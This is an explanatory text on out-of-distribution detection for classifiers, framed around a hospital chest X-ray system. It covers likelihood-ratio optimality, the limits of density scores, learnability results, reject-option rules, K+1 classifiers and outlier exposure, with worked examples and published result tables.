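WOODS has to learn from a limited sample of films. It is easier to work out what the best detector would do if somebody already knew exactly how ID and OOD inputs are spread, and the answer gives a standard for judging real detectors. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the probability density of ID inputs at $x$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ the density of OOD inputs. (A density is a probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed 1.)

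### The likelihood ratio

A detector flags every input in some region $F$. Its hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $A$ are

$$H(F)=\int_F p_{\text{out}}(x)\,dx,\qquad A(F)=\int_F p_{\text{in}}(x)\,dx.$$

The best detector has the largest $H$ among those with $A$ at most $\alpha$. Flagging a small region around $x$ adds false alarms in proportion to $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and hits in proportion to $p_{\text{out}}(x)$. The budget of false alarms should therefore go first to the regions with the most hits per false alarm, where the likelihood ratio is highest:

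$$r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

The proof is short. Let $F^*$ contain every input with $r(x)>t$, with $t$ set so that $A(F^*)=\alpha$, and let $F$ be any other region with $A(F)\le\alpha$. The quantity $p_{\text{out}}(x)-t\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is positive inside $F^*$ and zero or negative outside it, so no region has a larger total of it than $F^*$:

$$H(F^*)-t\,A(F^*)\ \ge\ H(F)-t\,A(F).$$

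Rearranging gives $H(F^*)-H(F)\ge t\,(\alpha-A(F))\ge 0$, so $F^*$ has at least as many hits as $F$. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). The ratio is the best score at every false-alarm rate, so it also has the highest possible AUROC (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021, *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*).

If a share $\pi$ of incoming inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a probability:

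$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x)=\frac{\pi r(x)}{\pi r(x)+1-\pi}.$$

A classifier with an added OOD class is trained to estimate this kind of probability from labelled outliers. The probability rises with $r$ for any $\pi$, so $\pi$ affects where to put the threshold but not how the inputs are ranked. With $r=10$, the probability is 91% if half of the inputs are OOD, 53% if a tenth are, and 9% if one in a hundred is.

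Neither formula contains a task label. The definition of OOD affects them only through what $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ cover. For a task-based detector, $p_{\text{in}}$ has to include pneumonia films from the new scanner, so the archive alone is not enough to estimate it. If the hospital uses the archive's density as $p_{\text{in}}$ anyway, with a $p_{\text{out}}$ that covers only other diseases on the old scanner, a pneumonia film from the new scanner may have zero density under both. The ratio is then $0/0$, which is undefined and does not determine a decision.

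### Why low density is not enough

Many task-agnostic detectors estimate only $p_{\text{in}}$ and flag inputs where it is low. This is optimal if $p_{\text{out}}$ has the same value $c$ everywhere, because then $r(x)=c/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. A constant is the only $p_{\text{out}}$ that makes it optimal for every $p_{\text{in}}$. If $p_{\text{out}}$ were higher at a point $a$ than at a point $b$, some $p_{\text{in}}$ would also be higher at $a$, but by a smaller factor. Then $r$ would be larger at $a$, but the detector would flag $b$ first because its density is lower. Other choices of $p_{\text{out}}$ can work for a particular $p_{\text{in}}$. For example, if $p_{\text{in}}$ is a bell curve, $p_{\text{out}}$ can be a wider one with the same centre.

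*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) credits Bishop with interpreting the density score as a ratio to a uniform density. An image drawn from a uniform density looks like television static, because each pixel's brightness is random and unrelated to its neighbours'. In a hospital, unexpected inputs are more likely to be images of knees than static.

For an example where low density fails, let $p_{\text{in}}$ be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $p_{\text{out}}$ be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Then

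$$r(x)=10\,e^{-49.5x^2}.$$

The ratio is highest at $x=0$, where it equals 10, so the best detector flags this point first. But $p_{\text{in}}$ is also highest there, so a density detector ranks it as the most typical point.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the ratio detector flags inputs between $-0.063$ and $0.063$ and catches 47% of the outliers. The density detector flags inputs beyond $\pm1.96$ and catches almost none, because those thresholds are nearly 20 outlier standard deviations from the centre. The AUROC is 0.937 for the ratio detector and 0.063 for the density detector, which ranks inputs in the reverse order.

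Some researchers replace the low-density test with a typicality test, which flags inputs whose log density is far from the average in either direction. The idea comes from high-dimensional distributions, where samples are rarely near the point of highest density. It does not help much here, because at a false-alarm rate of 5% the typicality test flags the same tails as the density detector. It starts to flag the centre only when the false-alarm rate exceeds about 16%.

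Density is the wrong score when the two distributions overlap, so an inaccurate density can detect OOD inputs better than the true one. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath took a Glow model, an image model with a computable density, trained on CIFAR-10 and treated its distribution as the true ID distribution. They then briefly trained a second, smaller Glow on 40,000 images generated by the first. The second model was a worse model of the ID images, but its density separated them from celebrity photographs with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

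### Changing the coordinates

Density also depends on how the hospital stores its data. It could record a pixel as a raw intensity or as the logarithm of that intensity, and either number can be recovered from the other. But the logarithm squeezes some values together and spreads others apart, and this changes their densities. In one dimension, if $u=f(x)$ and $f$ is increasing, the new density is

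$$p_U(u)=\frac{p_X(x)}{f'(x)}.$$

In the normal example, let $u=\Phi(x)$, the probability that an ID input is below $x$. The derivative of $\Phi$ is $p_{\text{in}}$, so the ID density of $u$ is $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)=1$ everywhere between 0 and 1. The density detector now gives every input the same score, so it cannot rank them. The typicality test also fails, because every input's log density equals the average.

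The change of coordinates leaves the ratio unchanged, because the same derivative divides both densities and cancels. The OOD density in the new coordinates is $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x) = r(x)$. It equals 10 at $u=0.5$, the new position of $x=0$. The best detector at a 5% false-alarm rate flags everything between $u=0.475$ and $u=0.525$.

Le Lan and Dinh consider an ID density that is positive everywhere on a convex input space. They prove that for any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates makes the ID density at each $x$ equal $s(x)$. Their construction changes only the last coordinate, stretching it by $p_{\text{in}}(x)/s(x)$ at each point. This divides $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ by the same factor, which leaves $s(x)$. A choice of coordinates can therefore make density agree with any ranking of inputs that such a score can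 express.

They also give an example in which nearly all pixels are close to black, a few are white, and even fewer are a particular dark grey. The white pixels occupy a thousandth of the volume of the black ones in colour space, so they have the same density despite being rarer. A density detector therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, although the white ones look like the outliers to a person.

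Le Lan and Dinh would accept an engineer choosing coordinates that seem sensible, as long as the engineer justifies the choice, because it amounts to a guess about where outliers will be. With a likelihood ratio, the engineer has to state that guess explicitly as a $p_{\text{out}}$.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath have a stronger reply. If ID inputs never occur where OOD inputs do, a perfect model gives every OOD input a density of zero, and no change of coordinates can raise zero above a positive number, so low density separates the two perfectly. They think this holds for pairs such as CIFAR-10 and house numbers, although they admit that nobody can test it. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical, because even slight Gaussian noise on the images makes every density positive. The two groups therefore also disagree about why the densities of trained image models cannot by themselves identify inputs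 like the training set, as *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame estimation error, while Le Lan and Dinh blame the use of density itself.

Each assumption seems reasonable for some films. Assuming no overlap is plausible for a knee film, which a chest archive would never produce, but tuberculosis can look just like pneumonia, so overlap between those films is probably real. Definition 1 in the benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues rules out overlap between input–label pairs, but this doesn't help a detector that sees only the inputs.

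### Learning the ratio from a mixture

The hospital has no sample of pure $p_{\text{out}}$, but the deployment mixture that WOODS uses, with density $p_{\text{mix}}=(1-\pi)p_{\text{in}}+\pi p_{\text{out}}$, is enough to rank films by $r$. Suppose an engineer trains a two-way classifier on equal numbers of ID films and mixture films. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the classifier's estimate $q(x)$ of the probability that a film came from the mixture approaches $p_{\text{mix}}/(p_{\text{mix}}+p_{\text{in}})$. Its odds are then

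$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}=\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}=(1-\pi)+\pi\,r(x).$$

For any $\pi$ above zero, this rises with $r$, so the classifier ranks films in the optimal order even though it wasn't given the number of OOD films or labels identifying them.

But the differences are hard to learn when outliers are rare. In the normal example with $\pi=0.1$, the odds range from 0.9 for inputs far from zero to 1.9 at zero. With $\pi=0.01$, they range only from 0.99 to 1.09, so a small error in the classifier can change how inputs are ranked. The identity also holds only if the ordinary films in the mixture follow $p_{\text{in}}$, which would no longer be true with a new scanner or during a flu season.

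Some decisions need the value of $r$, not just the order it gives the inputs. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) recovers this value using a set of inputs that are certain to be ID, meaning that $p_{\text{out}}$ is zero there. On these inputs $r=0$, so the odds equal $1-\pi$. Averaging the odds over the set therefore gives an estimate of $\pi$, and solving the identity for $r$ then gives the ratio everywhere else.

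Narasimhan and colleagues use a random sample of ID images as the certain set in their experiments. This is safe only if ID and OOD images hardly overlap. In the normal example, $r$ averages exactly 1 over random ID inputs, so the average odds are 1 and the method would estimate that there are no outliers.

### No detector works against every outlier distribution

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that some assumption about $p_{\text{out}}$ is unavoidable, even for a detector with perfect knowledge of $p_{\text{in}}$. Their detector gives each single input a score $\phi(x)$. The theorem's main condition is that, with positive probability, an ID input's score does not determine which input produced it. This condition is mild for images, since a single number replaces thousands of pixels.

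Under that condition, the detector does no better than chance on some OOD distributions that differ from the ID distribution. Redistributing the ID probability among inputs that share a score produces such a distribution. ID and OOD inputs then have the same distribution of scores, so the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the AUROC is 0.5.

For example, suppose the ID data follow a round two-dimensional normal distribution and the score is the log density, which depends only on a point's distance from the centre. Moving every point onto a single diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre leaves its score unchanged. The points now form a line instead of a round cloud, but a density detector cannot distinguish them from ID points.

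The distribution of outliers that defeats a detector depends on the detector. Scoring inputs by their distance from the diagonal, for example, would easily detect the line but fail on some other distribution. Any detector that accepts some inputs will miss every outlier if all the outliers are among those inputs, so the theorem is in a way unsurprising. But it means that even a perfect model of the archive would not be enough for the hospital, which still has to decide which outliers matter.

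### When can ID data alone be enough?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when a learner that sees only labelled ID data can do nearly as well as possible. Their detector is task-based. For a rule $h$, let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be its average loss on ID inputs and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ its average loss on OOD inputs. If OOD inputs have weight $\alpha$ (no longer a limit on false alarms), the overall risk is

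$$R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

The problem is learnable for a set $\mathcal{H}$ of rules and a collection of ID–OOD pairs if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk in $\mathcal{H}$ as the training set grows. The gap between the two risks must shrink at the same guaranteed rate for every pair in the collection.

A necessary condition is that

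$$\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R_{\text{out}}(h)\quad\text{for every }\alpha\text{ from 0 up to 1},$$

where inf is the lowest value that the rules can reach or approach. The training set has no OOD inputs, so the learned rule cannot depend on $\alpha$, and its risk plotted against $\alpha$ is a straight line. The lowest possible risk may be a curve, because different rules can be best for different values of $\alpha$. A straight line can match it everywhere only if it is straight too, and this requires rules that do nearly as well as possible on ID and OOD inputs at once.

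This condition can fail when the ID and OOD distributions overlap. In the normal example, accepting everything gives zero ID risk and flagging everything gives zero OOD risk, so the right-hand side is zero. But at $\alpha=0.5$ the best rule flags inputs between $-0.216$ and $0.216$, which misses 3% of outliers and flags 17% of ID inputs, for a risk of about 0.10. If the collection allows every ID–OOD pair, the problem is unlearnable whenever $\mathcal{H}$ contains rules that make different in-or-out decisions.

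This standard is demanding because one fixed set of decisions must suit every value of $\alpha$. Ranking by $r$ is optimal for every $\alpha$, and only the threshold has to change, but a learner with only ID data doesn't know $r$. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) adapts the theory to common evaluation metrics and again proves several impossibility theorems.

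The 2022 paper shows that even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if every input is flagged by some rule in $\mathcal{H}$, there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept, and the VC dimension (a measure of how flexible the set of rules is) is finite. Ordinary neural networks can have all three properties. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

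Digital images meet that requirement in principle. But the paper also shows that, with one ID class, $\mathcal{H}$ must contain every possible in-or-out rule, except perhaps the one that flags every input. Greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels allow $256^{784}$ different inputs, so there are $2^{256^{784}}$ possible rules, more than any practical network could represent.

The positive results rely on stronger assumptions about the data:

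| Assumption about the data | What makes detection learnable |
|---|---|
| A finite number of possible ID distributions, on a bounded input space | For each ID distribution, one rule is nearly best on it and on every OOD distribution that may accompany it (necessary and sufficient) |
| ID and OOD inputs together have a density between fixed positive limits, relative to a finite base measure | Some rule makes no errors, and $\mathcal{H}$ is not too flexible (sufficient) |
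| ID and OOD inputs are always at least a distance $\tau$ apart, on a closed and bounded input space | The ID classes are themselves learnable, and $\mathcal{H}$ is suitable (sufficient) |

The last row formalises far-OOD detection, where a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds as the training set grows. Once the training films cover the ID region densely enough, every new ID film is close to at least one training film, while every OOD film is still at least $\tau$ from all of them. The knee is probably far-OOD in this sense. Near-OOD inputs such as tuberculosis may overlap with the ID films, and the paper leaves a theory of when they are detectable as an open question.

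*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the uniform guarantee by letting the amount of data needed vary with the distributions. Several of the negative results then become positive. In practice, though, a hospital that doesn't know the distribution of its outliers can't work out how many films it needs.

### Rejecting likely mistakes as well

A hospital might want the system to hand over both OOD films and ID films that the classifier gets wrong, such as the small pneumothorax. Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best rule for rejecting both OOD inputs and likely misclassifications. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the penalty for rejecting an ID input, $c_{\text{out}}$ the penalty for accepting an OOD input, and $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$ the penalty for accepting an ID input and misclassifying it. These penalties also reflect how common OOD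 inputs are.

For a given $x$, the best class to predict is the most probable one, so the chance of error on an ID input is $1-\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)$. Accepting $x$ contributes

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\Bigl(1-\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)\Bigr)+c_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$$

to the total cost, and rejecting it contributes $c_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Dividing by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule. The system should reject $x$ when

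$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\Bigl(1-\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)\Bigr)+c_{\text{out}}\,r(x)>c_{\text{in}}.$$

Only the class probabilities in the first term need task labels, so a task-agnostic component could in principle supply the ratio, provided that its $p_{\text{out}}$ covers the right inputs. The rule rejects any input $x$ with $p_{\text{in}}(x)=0$. A hospital that uses its archive as $p_{\text{in}}$ would therefore reject the new scanner's films, even if it intended its detector to be task-based.

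Setting $c_{\text{out}}=0$ reduces the ideal detector to a threshold on the classifier's chance of error, known as Chow's rule. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace this cost-based approach to Chow's 1970 work. Setting $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}=1$ removes the cost of misclassification and reduces the detector to the likelihood-ratio test.

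In between, the two terms add up. Suppose that $c_{\text{in}}=0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}}=0.3$, so the loss for a misclassification is 0.6, and that the classifier gives its top class a probability of 90%. The first term is $0.6\times0.1=0.06$. If $r=0$, the system accepts the film. If $r=0.2$, the second term adds another 0.06 and the system rejects the film, although neither term alone would have been enough for rejection. The confidence needed for acceptance rises from 83% at $r=0$ to 93% at $r=0.2$, and above $r=1/3$ the system rejects the film at any confidence.

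*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that several different formulations of this problem share the same class of optimal strategies, so a designer should look for the same kind of strategy whichever formulation they choose.

Class probabilities cannot replace the ratio. Suppose that, given what is visible on a film, the chance of tuberculosis is 90%, of pneumonia 9.9%, and of the other two classes 0.1% together. A perfect three-class classifier that does not include tuberculosis rescales the remaining 10% to add up to one, which gives pneumonia 99%. Narasimhan and colleagues show that, because of this rescaling, a threshold on the maximum probability can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions, even when the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for ID inputs.

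In practice, a detector has to estimate both terms. Narasimhan and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-100 with existing OOD scores in place of the ratio. The first score is the sum of the absolute values of an image's features. The second, a residual score, measures the part of the features outside the directions in which training features mostly vary. The table gives the error on accepted images (lower is better), averaged over different rejection rates, with three times as much weight on accepting an OOD image as on misclassifying an ID one.

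| Method | House numbers (SVHN) | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.318 | 0.350 |
| Joint rule with the sum of feature values | 0.223 | 0.241 |
| Joint rule with the residual score | 0.204 | 0.461 |

With the residual score, the joint rule was the best of the three on house numbers and the worst on textures. The rule is optimal only when it uses the true ratio, which an off-the-shelf score may approximate poorly for some kinds of outlier.

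## How does a classifier with an added OOD class work?

An engineer who has examples of outliers can train a classifier to learn the likelihood ratio from them instead of using an off-the-shelf score. The simplest way is to add "OOD" to the list of classes.

### Training with K+1 outputs

The hospital first collects outliers, such as knee films and tuberculosis films, and removes any that belong to a task class. It labels the rest $K+1$, here 4, and mixes them with the labelled chest films. The loss for a film $x$ with label $y$ is the cross-entropy $-\log p_y(x)$, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, as in an ordinary four-class problem.

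With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs approach the true probabilities in the training mix. Write $P(\text{in}\mid x)$ for the probability that a film is ID, and $P(k\mid x,\text{in})$ for the probability of class $k$ if it is. Then

$$p_k(x)=P(\text{in}\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,\text{in})\quad\text{for }k\le K,\qquad p_{K+1}(x)=1-P(\text{in}\mid x).$$

Suppose a film has a 55% chance of being ID and, if it is, a 70% chance of showing pneumonia, a 20% chance of showing healthy lungs and a 10% chance of showing pneumothorax. The three task outputs are then 38.5%, 11% and 5.5%, and the OOD output is 45%. If the system returns the class with the largest output, it returns OOD, even though the film is probably ID. This happens because the ID probability is split among three classes. The system could instead return the most likely task class whenever the OOD output is below a threshold.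 With a threshold of 50%, it would return pneumonia.

These numbers depend on the share of outliers in the training mix. If half of the training films were OOD but only one in a hundred incoming films is, the correct OOD probability for this film is 0.8% instead of 45%. Taking the largest output would then flag far too many films as OOD.

With $K=1$, the same procedure gives a binary in/out classifier, which doesn't need diagnosis labels or predict diagnoses. It can also be added to an existing classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, to separate a classifier's softmax outputs on ID images from its outputs on photographs of food. The original classifier doesn't change, so its accuracy stays the same.

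Their detector had an average AUROC of 0.92 over five ID data sets, compared with 0.85 for the softmax baseline and 0.86 for outlier exposure, which retrains the classifier. Each ID data set was tested with six OOD sets, which did not include the food photographs. Most of the lead over outlier exposure came from one ID data set, of car models, where the detector scored 0.99 and outlier exposure scored 0.68. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure did slightly better, scoring 0.93 to the detector's 0.91.

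### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure keeps the $K$ task outputs and trains the network to be undecided about outliers. For labelled ID films $(x,y)$ and outliers $x'$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Bigl[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Bigr].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the probability $1/K$, and the weight $\lambda$ (not a threshold here) sets how much the outliers affect the loss. After training, the detector flags films whose largest class probability is low.

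Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out what a perfectly trained network would predict. At each $x$, the loss asks for the ID class probabilities with weight $P(\text{in}\mid x)$ and for equal probabilities with the remaining weight, so the best prediction is the mixture

$$p_k(x)=P(\text{in}\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,\text{in})+\frac{1-P(\text{in}\mid x)}{K}.$$

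The example film would get 53.5% for pneumonia, 26% for healthy and 20.5% for pneumothorax. These figures include the 45% chance that the film is OOD, which the network has divided equally among the three diagnoses.

So a K+1 classifier and outlier exposure estimate the same two quantities, the probability that an input is ID and the class probabilities if it is. They differ in how they combine them. Let $m(x)$ be the largest of the $P(k\mid x,\text{in})$. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare three confidence scores, and a low value of any of them indicates OOD:

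$$s_1=P(\text{in}\mid x),\qquad s_2=P(\text{in}\mid x)\,m(x),\qquad s_3=P(\text{in}\mid x)\Bigl(m(x)-\frac1K\Bigr)+\frac1K.$$

A K+1 classifier can provide $s_1$, one minus its OOD output, or $s_2$, its largest task output. Outlier exposure provides $s_3$. Only $s_1$ ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio, so it is the best score if later outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers. With $s_2$ and $s_3$, uncertainty about the diagnosis also makes a film look more OOD.

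The scores can rank films differently. Suppose film A is 90% likely to be ID, with a top class probability of 50%, and film B is 50% likely to be ID, with a top class probability of 80%. A K+1 classifier flags B before A under either of its scores ($s_2$ is 0.45 for A and 0.40 for B). Outlier exposure flags A before B, because $s_3$ is 0.48 for A and 0.57 for B.

As an extreme example, suppose a network has to identify the issuing country from a photograph of one side of a one-euro coin. One side is the same for every country, so the correct prediction for that side is an equal probability for each. If the training outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the network to predict the same equal probabilities for them, so the detector cannot tell a chip from the common side of a coin. A K+1 classifier can, because its OOD output is high for the chip and low for the coin. In the X-ray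 case, outlier exposure would similarly fail to separate outliers from a genuine chest film that fits all three diagnoses equally well.

In practice the difference is usually small. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the same type of network with each method, using about nine million varied photographs from the OpenImages collection as outliers. The table gives the FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. FPR95 here means the percentage of OOD images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images.

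| Detector | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Mean of seven OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline, no outliers | 47.9 | 60.4 | 53.0 |
| Outlier exposure ($s_3$) | 9.6 | 54.1 | 15.2 |
| K+1, OOD output ($s_1$) | 2.4 | 72.0 | 18.8 |
| K+1, largest task output ($s_2$) | 7.5 | 55.2 | 16.5 |

Training on outliers helped a lot on average, but on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, the OOD output did worse than a classifier trained without outliers. When CIFAR-100 was the ID data and CIFAR-10 was the OOD data, every method that used outliers did worse than the baseline. The baseline accepted 80.6% of the OOD images, compared with 84.6% for outlier exposure and 93.9% for the OOD output.

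One possible reason is that both CIFAR sets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, while the training outliers come from another collection. The OOD output may have partly learned to tell the collections apart, as a task-agnostic detector would. It was also worse than the baseline on other images from Tiny Images, which fits this explanation.

The experiments also show that learning the task helps a network decide whether an input is in or out of distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained one binary in/out classifier on its own and another that shared all but its last layer with a CIFAR-10 classifier. The mean FPR95 was 23.5% for the separate classifier and 19.6% for the shared one. For an unknown situation, they recommend $s_2$, from either a K+1 classifier or a shared network, as the safest choice.

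### When the outliers are all on one side

All these methods learn to separate the ID data from the outliers in the training set, and their answers can be badly wrong anywhere else. Suppose the ID data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the training outliers from one with mean 4, both with standard deviation 1 and in equal numbers. The log of the likelihood ratio is

$$\log r(x)=-\frac{(x-4)^2}{2}+\frac{x^2}{2}=4x-8.$$

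This is zero at $x=2$, halfway between the means, so a perfectly trained in/out classifier flags everything above 2. On new data from the same two distributions, it has a hit rate of 97.7% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

At $x=-4$, however, the log ratio is $-24$, so the classifier gives an OOD probability of about $e^{-24}$, or 4 in 100 billion. Yet this point is four standard deviations from the ID mean and eight from the outlier mean, and only about 3 in 100,000 ID inputs are as low. The OOD probability is even lower at $-4$ than at 0, the most typical ID input, where it is 0.03%. It keeps falling as $x$ decreases.

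The probability at $-4$ is correct if every input comes from one of the two training distributions, because the outlier distribution is even less likely to produce such a point. More data from the same distributions would therefore not help. Outlier exposure has the same problem, since it relies on the same $P(\text{in}\mid x)$. The scores $s_2$ and $s_3$ help somewhat, but only where the classifier is unsure which class to choose. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that including the class probabilities helped when house numbers were the only training outliers.

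More varied outliers are a better remedy. If the training outliers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, the ratio becomes

$$r(x)=\tfrac14\,e^{15x^2/32},$$

and the OOD probability is 99.8% at both $-4$ and 4. Surrounding the ID data is easy in one dimension, where there are only two sides. Images can differ from the ID data in thousands of ways, and a collection of outliers may cover only a few of them.

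### Several outlier classes

Hospitals already have a source of varied outliers in diseases too rare to be classes of their own. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used them in a system that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. The 26 most common conditions, each with at least 100 cases, were the task classes, and the other 199 were outliers. The researchers used 68 of the outlier conditions for training, another 66 for choosing settings and the remaining 65 for testing, so every outlier in the test showed a condition the network had never seen.

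A single OOD class would have to contain everything from rashes to nail diseases. Roy and colleagues instead gave each of the 68 training outlier conditions its own output, even though some had only one or two cases. The network therefore had 94 outputs, and its OOD score was the sum of the 68 outlier probabilities. An unfamiliar condition might look a little like ten of the known outliers and receive a probability of 6% for each. None of these would be the largest output, but together they give an OOD score of 60%.

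Their hierarchical loss rewards this total as well as the exact label:

$$-\log p_y(x)-\lambda\log P_{\text{group}}(x).$$

Here $P_{\text{group}}(x)$ is the summed probability of the 26 task classes if the case belongs to one of them, and of the 68 outlier classes otherwise. For an outlier case, the second term raises the probability of the outlier group as a whole. Roy and colleagues argue that this helps the network generalise to unseen conditions.

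The table gives averages over five training runs. Accuracy is the share of cases from the 26 task classes that the network diagnosed correctly.

| Training | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax baseline | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One OOD class | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 outlier classes | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| 68 outlier classes, hierarchical loss with $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.794 | 74.0% |
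| 68 outlier classes, hierarchical loss with $\lambda=1$ | 0.713 | 50.5% |

Splitting the outliers into classes improved both detection and diagnosis. The group term added only about 0.01 to the AUROC, roughly the variation between runs, and giving it too much weight ruined the diagnoses. When the researchers started from each of three other pre-trained networks, combining separate classes with the group term raised the AUROC by 0.020 to 0.023 over a single OOD class, but accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points each time. Their best system averaged five differently trained networks and reached an AUROC of 0.830.

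Detection also improved with more outlier conditions. The AUROC was 0.731 with 17 conditions, hardly better than with none, and rose to 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. The number of outlier cases also rose, from 230 to 1,111, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The AUROC was still rising at 68 conditions, and Roy and colleagues expect more outliers to improve it further.

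This design also suits a task-based detector because the outliers came from the same clinics as the ordinary cases, so the classifier could not easily tell them apart by the type of camera. If the tuberculosis films came from another hospital's archive, however, the X-ray network could learn to recognise that hospital's scanner instead of the disease.

### Synthetic outliers

An engineer with no real outliers can make some, for example from uniform noise, which gives every pixel a random value. This noise surrounds the ID data on all sides, so in principle it avoids the one-sided failure. But Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier trained against uniform noise ranks inputs exactly as the ID density does, and so shares all the weaknesses of that score. They also doubt that a network trained to tell photographs from noise learns much about photographs of other things.

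Noise is also inefficient, because it would take a massive number of noise samples to fill a high-dimensional space properly (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022, *Exposing Outlier Exposure*).

Altered ID images are closer to the outliers that might appear in a factory or hospital. Ding and colleagues' DRA uses cut-and-paste anomalies of this kind, and Liznerski and colleagues note that several leading methods for finding manufacturing defects train on synthetic anomalies. For a task-based detector, though, the alteration has to change the correct label, so a blurred pneumonia X-ray would not be a suitable outlier.

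A method can also alter real outliers. ATOM, a K+1 method described by Bitterwolf and colleagues, trains on outliers that are hard for the current network and adds small adversarial changes, which are designed to mislead it.

An outlier class can also be defined in words. CLIP is a network trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to measure how well a text matches an image. Liznerski and colleagues gave it two descriptions, "a photo of a" followed by the name of the normal class, and "a photo of something". An image's OOD score was its softmax probability for the second description. With no further training, this gave an AUROC of 0.985 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.590 on handwritten digits. Further training with real outliers raised the AUROC on digits to 0.960.

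### How similar must the training outliers be?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an added OOD class works only when the training outliers are very similar to those that arrive later. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the OOD class, and then tested it on the remaining classes. It detected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but did not reliably detect hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This is the one-sided failure with real images, since the training set contained no small animals labeled as OOD.

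But the test used only two outlier classes, so it doesn't show that a broad collection of outliers would fail in the same way. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on varied photographs rejected nearly all house numbers and all random noise.

Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and a larger set of outliers, TIN-597. It improved detection on most of the six OOD sets, but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very different from photographs. It also lowered classification accuracy by over 10% on images with covariate shift, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images and pictures of the same classes from other collections.

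This is a serious problem for a task-based detector, because it should accept these images and the classifier should still get them right. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell, although that isn't inevitable. Bitterwolf and colleagues' classifier was 95.1% accurate with outlier exposure and 95.2% accurate without it.

Liznerski and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They trained a binary classifier to separate one normal class of images, such as airplanes, from random photographs used as outliers. They first removed from the outliers any classes that would serve as anomalies in the test. On 30 ImageNet classes, about 256 random outliers were enough to beat the best earlier method, which had an AUROC of 0.916. With the full set of outliers, the classifier reached 0.977.

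Both results make sense given the outliers used. In the ImageNet test, the anomalies and the training outliers were all photographs of other objects. A random sample of 256 such photographs probably differs from airplanes in most of the ways that the anomalies do, whereas cups and skyscrapers differ from porcupines in only a few.

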